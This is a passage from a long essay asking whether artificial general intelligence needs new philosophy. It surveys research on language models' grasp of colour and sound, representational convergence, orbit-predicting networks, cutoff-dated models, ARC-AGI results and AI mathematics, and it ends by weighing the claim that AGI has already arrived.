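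Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus receives only the words sent over the cable, so they conclude that it could not learn meaning however long it listened. Unlike Searle's man in the Chinese room, who gives perfect answers, the octopus eventually gives bad ones, so their argument is about performance and can be tested by experiment.

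Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't cleanly refute Bender and Koller's argument, because most of these chatbots were also trained on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers. The octopus, however, had less to learn from than a language model does, since it had only overheard two people chatting, while a language model's training text includes survival guides, woodworking manuals and physics textbooks.

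The same problem affects a second thought experiment, about a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Bender and Koller stipulate that the model never sees a program's inputs and outputs, and they think it could not learn what the programs do. Real code, however, often includes tests, which might state that add(2, 3) should return 5. English text likewise reports that coconuts are hard, float and fall from palm trees. How much a model can learn from text depends on how much of the world's structure is recorded in such reports. Colour is a good test because scientists have measured how people see it, and a model trained only on text has never seen it.

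### Colour, sound and taste

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the samples given that name and located the average in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. They also took the numbers that represent each name inside BERT, a Google language model trained only on text, averaging over 366 simple sentences of the form "the skirt is red".

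Eighteen names make 153 pairs. Abdou and colleagues checked whether the pairs that are more alike in CIELAB are also more alike in BERT, and scored the match as

τ = (comparisons that agree − comparisons that disagree) ÷ all comparisons

BERT's best layer scored 0.24, meaning about 62% of the comparisons agreed, against 50% by chance. Shuffling the colours removed the effect. The resemblance is real but weak. A simple count of the words within three places of each colour name scored 0.17.

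A second measure looks more impressive. Abdou and colleagues used a linear formula to predict a colour sample's coordinates from BERT's numbers for the names people had given it. The formula explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did when they shuffled the colours. However, similar samples get similar mixtures of names, so even arbitrary numbers for the names might have worked fairly well. Using word counts instead of BERT's numbers gave 70 to 72 points.

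Larger models gave much clearer results. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate how similar two colours, sounds or flavours were. Each question described the items in text and included three examples of human ratings. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and measured how well the averages correlated with people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

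| What the models compared | Number of items | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The low figure for consonants is better than it looks, because people don't agree about consonants either. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at only 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. They collected both datasets themselves, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The models also reproduced finer patterns, such as rating notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. A plot of GPT-4's colour ratings formed the colour wheel.

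GPT-4's training on pictures as well as text probably doesn't explain its success with colour, because its lead over the average of the other two models was 0.15 for colour and 0.16 for pitch, where pictures would be little help. A more serious worry is that the questions gave colours as the codes web designers use. The code for pure red, #FF0000, specifies full red with no green or blue, so a model could partly succeed by comparing the numbers.

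Arithmetic on the codes would give the same result in every language, however. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 divided the same colours differently when it answered in Russian. It chose *siniy* for 18 of the 330 samples and *goluboy* for 33, while Russian speakers' most common choice was *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26. GPT-4 matched people less well elsewhere, calling 46 samples turquoise in English when people did so for only 15.

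A later study, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), compared people's and models' ratings of how strongly words are associated with each sense. Larger models came closer to human ratings, but every model's ratings differed from people's more than people's differed from one another. GPT-4 did better than the newer GPT-4o.

All these experiments test for structure. They show that a model can learn from text that orange is closer to red than to blue, the kind of fact Mary could have learned in her black-and-white room. Supporters of the structure claim can accept every result, because no correlation between two sets of ratings could show whether a model experiences red. However, none of the ratings seemed to require that experience.

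Bender and Koller are right that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. A pattern of similarities doesn't determine what the words refer to, which is Newman's objection on a small scale. Engineers can connect the words to objects by training a model on labelled pictures, and a few pictures may be enough if the model already represents how coconuts relate to palms, husks and bowling balls.

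### Do different networks arrive at the same categories?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are becoming more alike. They found that as vision models and language models grow, they match more closely in which things they represent as similar. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances. If training instead produced a different set of categories every time, builders might still need an ontology to choose among them.

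Researchers compare two networks by checking whether they place the same items close together, because the numbers inside them can't be compared directly, just as grid references can't be compared between maps with different scales. Suppose they give 1,000 photographs to a vision model and the photographs' captions to a language model. For each photograph, they list the ten other photographs closest to it in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If three of those captions belong to photographs on the first list, the overlap is 30%. They then average the overlap over all the photographs. Unrelated models would overlap by about 1%.

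*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis by treating pictures, texts and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality, just as a cylinder can cast both a round shadow and a rectangular one. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a more formal version, in which each kind of data comes from the same hidden space through its own generating process, and learning reverses that process, except for differences such as rotation and scale.

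Huh and colleagues also say what the shared model would contain. In it, the closeness of two events *a* and *b* reflects how much more often they happen together than they would by chance:

closeness = log(P(*a* and *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*)))

If lightning and thunder each occur in one hour out of 50, they would coincide by chance in one hour out of 2,500. If they actually coincide in one hour out of 100, that is 25 times as often, and a good model of the weather should put them close together.

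*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models converge but rejects this explanation. It objects that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations could not converge on them. Defenders could reply that the models are converging on similar estimates of those probabilities, which would be a more modest and less Platonic claim.

Other critics doubt the measurements. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when researchers measure similarity by counting shared neighbours. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that larger models offer more room for accidental correlations, and that these may produce some of the apparent convergence.

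*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds an objection from philosophy. Similarity measures can't distinguish "cow" from "cow or badly lit horse", a problem they share with causal theories of meaning. Two models might agree perfectly because both lump cows together with the fields they stand in. A simpler explanation for agreement is that people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so models trained on them may be converging on what people notice and find worth recording.

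That would still be good news for someone trying to build AGI, because human categories are good enough for human-level work and nobody had to write them down for these models. It would be less encouraging for anyone who hopes models will find better categories than ours.

### A model that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained those paths by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict planets' paths would also learn the force that explains them. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new examples.

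They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had already worked out something like force should have needed only a few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

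In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used software to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions in each of five samples. They got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and didn't depend on distance. When they gave another program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

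Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and the networks' top prediction for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, the boards it produced were often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real ones. The original training had rewarded the network for predicting moves, and it had learned about as much of the board as that required.

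The force test was harder than it looks because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Doubling Earth's mass would shorten the year by about 47 seconds. The network received positions only to the nearest two million kilometres, roughly, so the orbits contained practically no information about the planets' masses, which the force depends on. This may explain some of the errors, but it doesn't explain why a formula would leave out distance.

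In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated what had gone wrong and changed the training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label. The untrained network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and even after training its map of space was badly distorted. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead of labels, and added small random errors to the positions during training so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes.

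With these changes the network predicted orbits well but still did not represent forces accurately. That took a third change, which was to let it see only the last two positions. The reason is clear from a standard approximation:

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units that make the sun's pull there equal to 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. If its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull lowers the first coordinate by 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, so the planet actually moves to (0.980, 0.199). A network given only two positions has to compute the pull to predict this correctly, but with a hundred positions it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve instead.

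Liu and colleagues checked how well they could read each quantity from the network's internal numbers, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw a hundred positions also predicted orbits better, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to small errors. A programmer who cared only about accurate predictions would have kept that network and never obtained Newton's forces. This supports Deutsch's view that prediction differs from explanation, and that judging models by their predictions can lead builders away from explanation.

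The remedy, however, was an engineering change that required no new philosophy. Deutsch's defenders can reply that people supplied the physics. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more, and they admit that they could find force inside the network only because they knew to look for it. The network did not write down an equation. Their test was also easier, since every sun had the same pull and the planets' masses did not matter. An earlier attempt, which Vafa and colleagues mention, recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the network.

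### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A chess program offers a better chance of finding concepts that people didn't supply. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) devised a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero's network and looked for ones that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge. They used positions that illustrated these concepts to teach four top grandmasters, and all four got better at solving such positions.

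The study is fair evidence that training can produce new and useful concepts and that people can learn them. If the concepts had been quirks of the network unrelated to good chess, studying them should not have helped the grandmasters find good moves. However, four players are a small sample, and strong players might improve at any unfamiliar kind of puzzle with practice.

However, the concepts are all about chess. The programmers gave AlphaZero the board, the pieces, the rules and a definition of winning, so it had no opportunity to revise its basic categories. People also had to find the concepts and turn them into lessons. Deutsch could accept the result and still say that having new ideas within a game differs from rethinking what the game is about.

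### Training that stops at a date

Changes in basic categories are rare even in science. In 1915 Einstein replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. In Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity by itself. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI". *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version, in which an AI tries to rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

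The date limit is essential because current models were trained on accounts of the breakthroughs. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this matters in an experiment. A 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model was given pairs of rival proposals and had to identify which one reinterpreted the accepted picture. For example, some astronomers explained the faintness of distant exploding stars by dark energy, and others by grey dust. The model was given each pair with its real names, with every name disguised, and with both the names disguised and no statistics on how well each proposal fitted the data. There were twelve trials per case, and guessing would be right half the time.

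| Case | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without the names, the model did no better than guessing overall. It did better on relativity, probably only because the formulas contain the expression 1 ÷ √(1 − v²), which is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Five cases and one fairly small model aren't enough to establish what larger models would do. But the results show that a model's fluent account of a scientific revolution is poor evidence that it could have come up with the new ideas itself.

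Several groups have trained models on old text. The largest one described in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1931. Its answers express doubt that there will be a second world war. When its developers showed it examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, it solved a few simple problems. In one, it produced a decoder for a cipher by changing an addition in the encoding program to a subtraction. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, because books already described general relativity by 1930.

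Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960. Talkie's developers found that, despite their filters, the model had learned something about Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. They also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers during later training, and this could pass on modern ideas.

Researchers look for leaks of later knowledge by measuring a model's surprise, meaning how low a probability it assigns, at descriptions of events from different years. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and also asks the model questions about them. Surprise rises around the cutoff, as expected if the model has no later knowledge. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which studies a model trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840, found that surprise also rose after that date in models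 trained on later text, including one trained on the same history used as the test. A rise in surprise therefore doesn't prove that a model is free of later knowledge.

Nobody appears to have run Hassabis's exact test on a model anywhere near as capable as today's best. The closest attempt is the Machina Mirabilis project, in which an AI limited to knowledge from the early twentieth century tried to discover relativity and quantum physics. Berecki reports in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a short Croatian news article, that it failed.

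Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, would expect larger models to fail too. Tom Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, thinks that language models can find patterns and are quickly learning to prove theorems, but lack a way to invent new explanations. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* sets out his reasoning. A network learns by reducing its errors, and Newton's theory made hardly any. The only known one was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by an undiscovered planet. Zahavy believes that Einstein started by imagining how free fall would feel, which a system without a body could not do. He grants that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

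Zahavy is right that the observations of the time gave little reason to abandon Newton, but Einstein also had a theoretical reason. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, which contradicts Einstein's 1905 theory that nothing can travel faster than light. A program could detect a contradiction between two accepted theories without new data and try to remove it. Einstein took years to find the right way to do this, and Zahavy may be right that no current model could.

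A failure would be hard to interpret because the model might simply be too weak. There is much less old text than modern text to train on. Talkie's developers estimate that they could collect enough for a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, and a cutoff of 1911 would leave less. Passing the test would also require more than human-level ability, since thousands of physicists had the same knowledge in 1911 and only one produced the theory.

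A success would be easier to interpret if the training text included nothing written after the cutoff year, but the choice of year would still matter. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent and predicted that the sun would bend starlight. A model that went from there to general relativity would have finished work that Einstein had already begun. Its success would still refute the claim that a machine needs new philosophy from its builders before it can produce a new account of space and time.

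## What systems in use have achieved

Working out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle is far easier than rediscovering general relativity, but the solver still has to think of something that nobody supplied. If AGI requires new philosophy, systems built without it should continue to lack some ability of this kind. Nobody can test that prediction until someone names the ability, and the organisers of a puzzle competition came close to doing so in 2024.

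### Puzzles that need a new rule

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Suppose that in every example a blue square starts above a red line and ends resting on it, but in the new grid the red line runs down the left side. If the rule is "the square falls", the square should drop to the bottom, but if the rule is "the square moves to the line", it should slide left. Both rules fit the examples, but most people would choose the second, because the red line plays no part in the first.

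*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) explains that the ARC-AGI benchmark is meant to measure how well a system generalises to new tasks, rather than its skill at tasks it can prepare for. In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop offered more than a million dollars in prizes for beating it with open-source software. The best score had risen only from 20% to 34% since the benchmark's early days. In its announcement, ARC Prize (2024) wrote, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." It argued that language models memorise patterns of reasoning, cannot produce new reasoning in new situations, and would not learn to do so by getting bigger.

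The organisers wanted architectures or algorithms that would let a system learn during the test. These are ideas about how to build a machine, so the request differs from Deutsch's, although it sounds similar. By December the best entry had reached 55.5%. ARC Prize (2024) then announced that progress was no longer stalled but that new ideas were still necessary. It took the fact that the benchmark remained unbeaten as strong evidence that nobody yet had the solution. Two weeks later OpenAI reported that a preview of its o3 model had scored 87.5%, above the competition's target of 85%, using far more computation than the rules allowed.

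Much of the progress came from letting systems search and learn while they worked on a puzzle. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 5% of the puzzles when it answered directly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, scored 43% by having it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and using the ones that reproduced the examples to transform the new grid. Other teams used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's examples before the network answers that puzzle. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) singled out refinement loops, in which a system drafts an answer, checks it and uses the errors to write a better draft, but ARC Prize still thought that AGI needed new ideas.

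These methods resemble conjecture and criticism, and a follower of Deutsch could fairly claim some credit for Popper. GPT-4o's first answers were poor, and it did much better when a program could discard the bad ones. But criticism in Greenblatt's system meant running a program and comparing two grids. He didn't need a theory of how people criticise explanations, and Popper had published his general idea in 1934. The organisers were right that ideas were missing, and those ideas came from engineering.

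Brute-force search could also solve many of the benchmark's puzzles. ARC Prize later calculated that the teams competing in 2020, all of which used some form of it, had between them solved 49% of the private puzzles. High scores on the original puzzles are therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence than the benchmark's makers had hoped.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to try the controls to find out what they do, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on about 500 members of the public, whom the organisers did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.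 A system's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs.

The best score at the release was 0.50%. By the end of July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 30%. In September GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves.

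The Standard harness lets a model leave notes for the next turn but discards the reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the older part when the record grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers replied that official scores leave out each company's own settings to keep the comparison fair. Many reports nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, and admits that The Next Web's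 own coverage had also used the 99.9% figure.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort help to explain what the second harness changed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When the harness preserved its reasoning, Astra did almost equally well at every effort setting. Most of its difficulty with the Standard harness therefore seems to have been in keeping track of what it had worked out, which preserving the reasoning fixed. Oddly, low effort did worse than none, which suggests that the Standard scores are noisy.

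Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% with the same Standard harness, so a difference in harness can't explain the gain. ARC Prize describes how Astra plays but not what OpenAI changed in training it, so nobody can credit the gain to a particular idea. There is no sign that it came from a philosophical discovery at OpenAI, though that is possible.

Astra's notes show more about its abilities than the scores do. Astra reduced each game to a compact set of symbols. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate test where Astra could run its own code, it wrote a program for finding its way through a maze with guards. It then added programs for fighting, for predicting the guards' patrols and for comparing its predictions with what happened next.

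The designers had not supplied these categories, which went well beyond listing which buttons to press. Astra wrote down rules that a person can read, test and correct, whereas the network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law had fitted a curve. Those rules are a modest form of explanatory knowledge about worlds that somebody had designed to be understood.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But the Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not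 prove that. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations in life lack.

September's results may understate what machines can now do with an unfamiliar game, because newer models have since appeared. In *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, though he found it a step backwards in many kinds of usefulness. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of ability.

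### Proofs and papers

Someone who designs a game already knows how to win it, so we have to look at research to find out whether a machine can create new knowledge. Mathematics is the easiest place to start, because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. Programmers can't list unknown proofs in advance, as Deutsch would point out, but they can write a program that recognises one.

OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks. The conjecture is that in any network where removing a single link never cuts one part off from another, some collection of closed loops together uses every link exactly twice. The edges of a cube are an easy case, because the outlines of its six faces are closed loops and each edge borders two faces. The hard part is proving that such loops exist for every network of this kind, including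 those whose links aren't the edges of a simple solid.

Famous successes don't show how often the same methods fail. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested AI on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the run with a fixed budget, the AI solved two, or about 3%. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The number of manuscripts is also hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model attempted.

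Mathematicians also disagree about how original this work is. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give little weight to the solutions to Erdős's problems known at the time. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that language models mainly search existing techniques quickly and recombine them, and add that some of these problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion among philosophers on Leiter Reports, someone asked whether the proofs contained new tricks or only familiar methods. Someone replied, based on a recent paper, that they were somewhere in between, but closer to familiar methods.

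Plenty of published human mathematics would get the same verdict. For Deutsch's argument, it matters that some of these results were new and that people could not have written them into the program beforehand. He could still distinguish a proof from an explanation, since Lean would accept a proof that establishes a theorem by checking thousands of cases, even if it left readers with no idea why the theorem is true.

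AI systems have done less well at research whose results can't be checked automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

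Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges already had their own answers in mind. Still, both Deutsch and engineers would expect the contrast with mathematics. Deutsch thinks judging explanations takes the same ability as creating them, so machines should struggle where no simple program can do the judging. Engineers would expect the contrast because training works best when there is a clear signal of success. Separating the two views would require testing whether systems get better at judging research with more practice and better feedback, as they did at ARC-AGI-3.

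### Deutsch's answer to Altman

Deutsch has since discussed the question with Sam Altman in a public conversation on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman posed a hypothetical, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it ...*, in which GPT-8 works out quantum gravity a few years from now, reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity. It can also explain how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on that one. The Decoder reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

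In 2012 Deutsch had argued that no list of outputs could define an AGI. He can still treat the story as evidence, because evidence for something doesn't have to define it. A fever is evidence of an infection, but a person can have either without the other. Deutsch still denies that anyone can test for AGI the way programmers test software. The story would matter to him as evidence that the machine had chosen for itself what to work on.

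A language model's account of its reasons would be weak evidence by itself, because the model can write a plausible account whether or not those reasons had anything to do with its answer. People sometimes do this too. The account would be stronger evidence if the model's developers could compare it with a record of the model's work, including the ideas it tried and dropped.

Deutsch's answer makes it easier to test the claim that AGI requires new philosophy. If GPT-8 did all this, and its builders had no theory of how minds create explanations, he would have to give up the view that such a theory must come first. Velthoven and Marcus could not concede this, because they credit any explanation a machine prints to its reader.

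Today's results are a long way from what Altman described. Mathematicians wrote the Erdős problems, and anyone can tell whether a proof solves one. Physicists don't agree on what a theory of quantum gravity should look like, and an experiment to test one may be out of reach. Today's systems are even further from choosing their own problems. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to guess the goal, but its designer set that goal, and human researchers chose the questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave to their agents. A model will suggest a research problem if someone asks for one. Deutsch would want to know whether it kept to that problem over months, for reasons of its own, and dropped it for a better one.

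Windows Central objects that a machine might solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. Anyone who defines AGI by breadth of performance should agree, but Deutsch would not, because he thinks the ability to create explanations is the same whatever the subject.

### The claim that AGI is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* commentary that Feser and Maudlin criticised, concludes that current language models have general intelligence and that no further result is needed to show it. The commentary is by four researchers at the University of California San Diego: the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen. They see their argument as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning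 people use when they see wet streets and conclude that it rained overnight. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Language models do well at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that are new to them.
2. When people do this, we conclude that they have general intelligence, without looking inside their heads.
3. If language models only recombined patterns from their training text, they should fail at truly new problems.
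4. So general intelligence is the best explanation of what they do.

The commentary uses three levels of evidence, according to Erika Johnson's report for the university. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which Chen and colleagues do not require because very few people achieve it. They hold that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a brain like ours or a body.

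Some of the replies dispute the facts in the first step. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same final ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. They conclude that current systems remain brittle outside the tests that companies train them for. On Leiter Reports, one contributor noted that chatbots could draw a possum but labeled its body parts almost at random. Another thought this was an engineering fault that would probably disappear within one to three years. These claims are about particular models at particular times, so researchers can settle them by testing the next model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues called current systems brittle, for example, before Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer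 actions than most people need, though judging news sources is far messier than playing those games.

The third step faces a more technical challenge. Some critics say that language models can only interpolate, meaning that they fill in between examples they have seen, and never extrapolate beyond them. One contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion replied that almost everything counts as extrapolation when the data have enough dimensions. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model has seen *n* examples, each described by *d* independent numbers. A new value for one of those numbers is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the order from lowest to highest, and it falls outside the known range only if it comes first or last. The chance that the new example lies within the known range on every number is therefore

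((n − 1) ÷ (n + 1))ᵈ

If each example is described by ten independent numbers, a new example has a 98% chance of falling within the range of 1,000 earlier examples on every number. The chance drops to about 14% with 1,000 numbers and about two in a billion with 10,000. Real data are less extreme, because the numbers that describe a picture or a sentence depend heavily on one another. Even so, a critic who says a system does "only interpolation" has to specify which dimensions count before anyone can check the claim.

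Maudlin accepts that we infer other people's intelligence as the best explanation of their behaviour, but he adds in his comment on Daily Nous that such an inference has to use everything we know. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if she knows that many people have spent years making things that look like apples. We likewise know that a person has a human brain, and that a large team of engineers built the language model. This is a good objection to the second step, but it weakens the inference without reversing it. Research into how networks produce their answers could strengthen the inference or weaken it further.

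In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the inference altogether. He argues that predicting the next word or part of a word sufficiently explains what language models do, so we do not need to add intelligence to the explanation. He would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

This standard is mistaken because a description of a mechanism and a description of an ability can both be true of the same system. If neuroscientists explained every word a person spoke by the firing of neurons, nobody would conclude that the person was unintelligent. Saying that a system predicts the next word also leaves most of its behaviour unexplained, since that description fits GPT-2 equally well, and GPT-2's advice on bears was useless. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but his standard would exclude any machine whose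 makers understood how it worked.

Other replies concern what "general intelligence" means, so no experimental result would refute them. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that controlling one's body is arguably one of the human cognitive tasks in Chen and colleagues' definition, yet they call requiring a body a human-centred bias. Will Conner thought that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals of its own. Chen and colleagues had granted that language models don't do this, and compared them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked.

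Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse them of weakening the term, and favour Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. *Turing cycles*, a reply on a philosopher's blog, questions whether there is a single thing to define. It treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the whole case to functionalism. Feser objects that no amount of behaviour can reveal a grasp of meaning.

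A contributor to Leiter Reports doubted that there is an "it" to be intelligent. The same model runs thousands of conversations at once, most with no access to the others, and the company that sells it decides where one version ends and the next begins. Whether these conversations count as one widely competent system or many separate ones is partly a matter of convention, which benchmark scores cannot settle.

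Whether these systems disprove the requirement claim depends on how AGI is defined. If language models already count as AGI, engineers have built it without the understanding that Deutsch said they would need, and the claim is false. Bergen, one of the commentary's four authors, says of the models, "we do not understand why we were successful". If AGI also has to choose and pursue its own problems, nobody has built it yet, and the claim could still be true.

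## What researchers say is still missing

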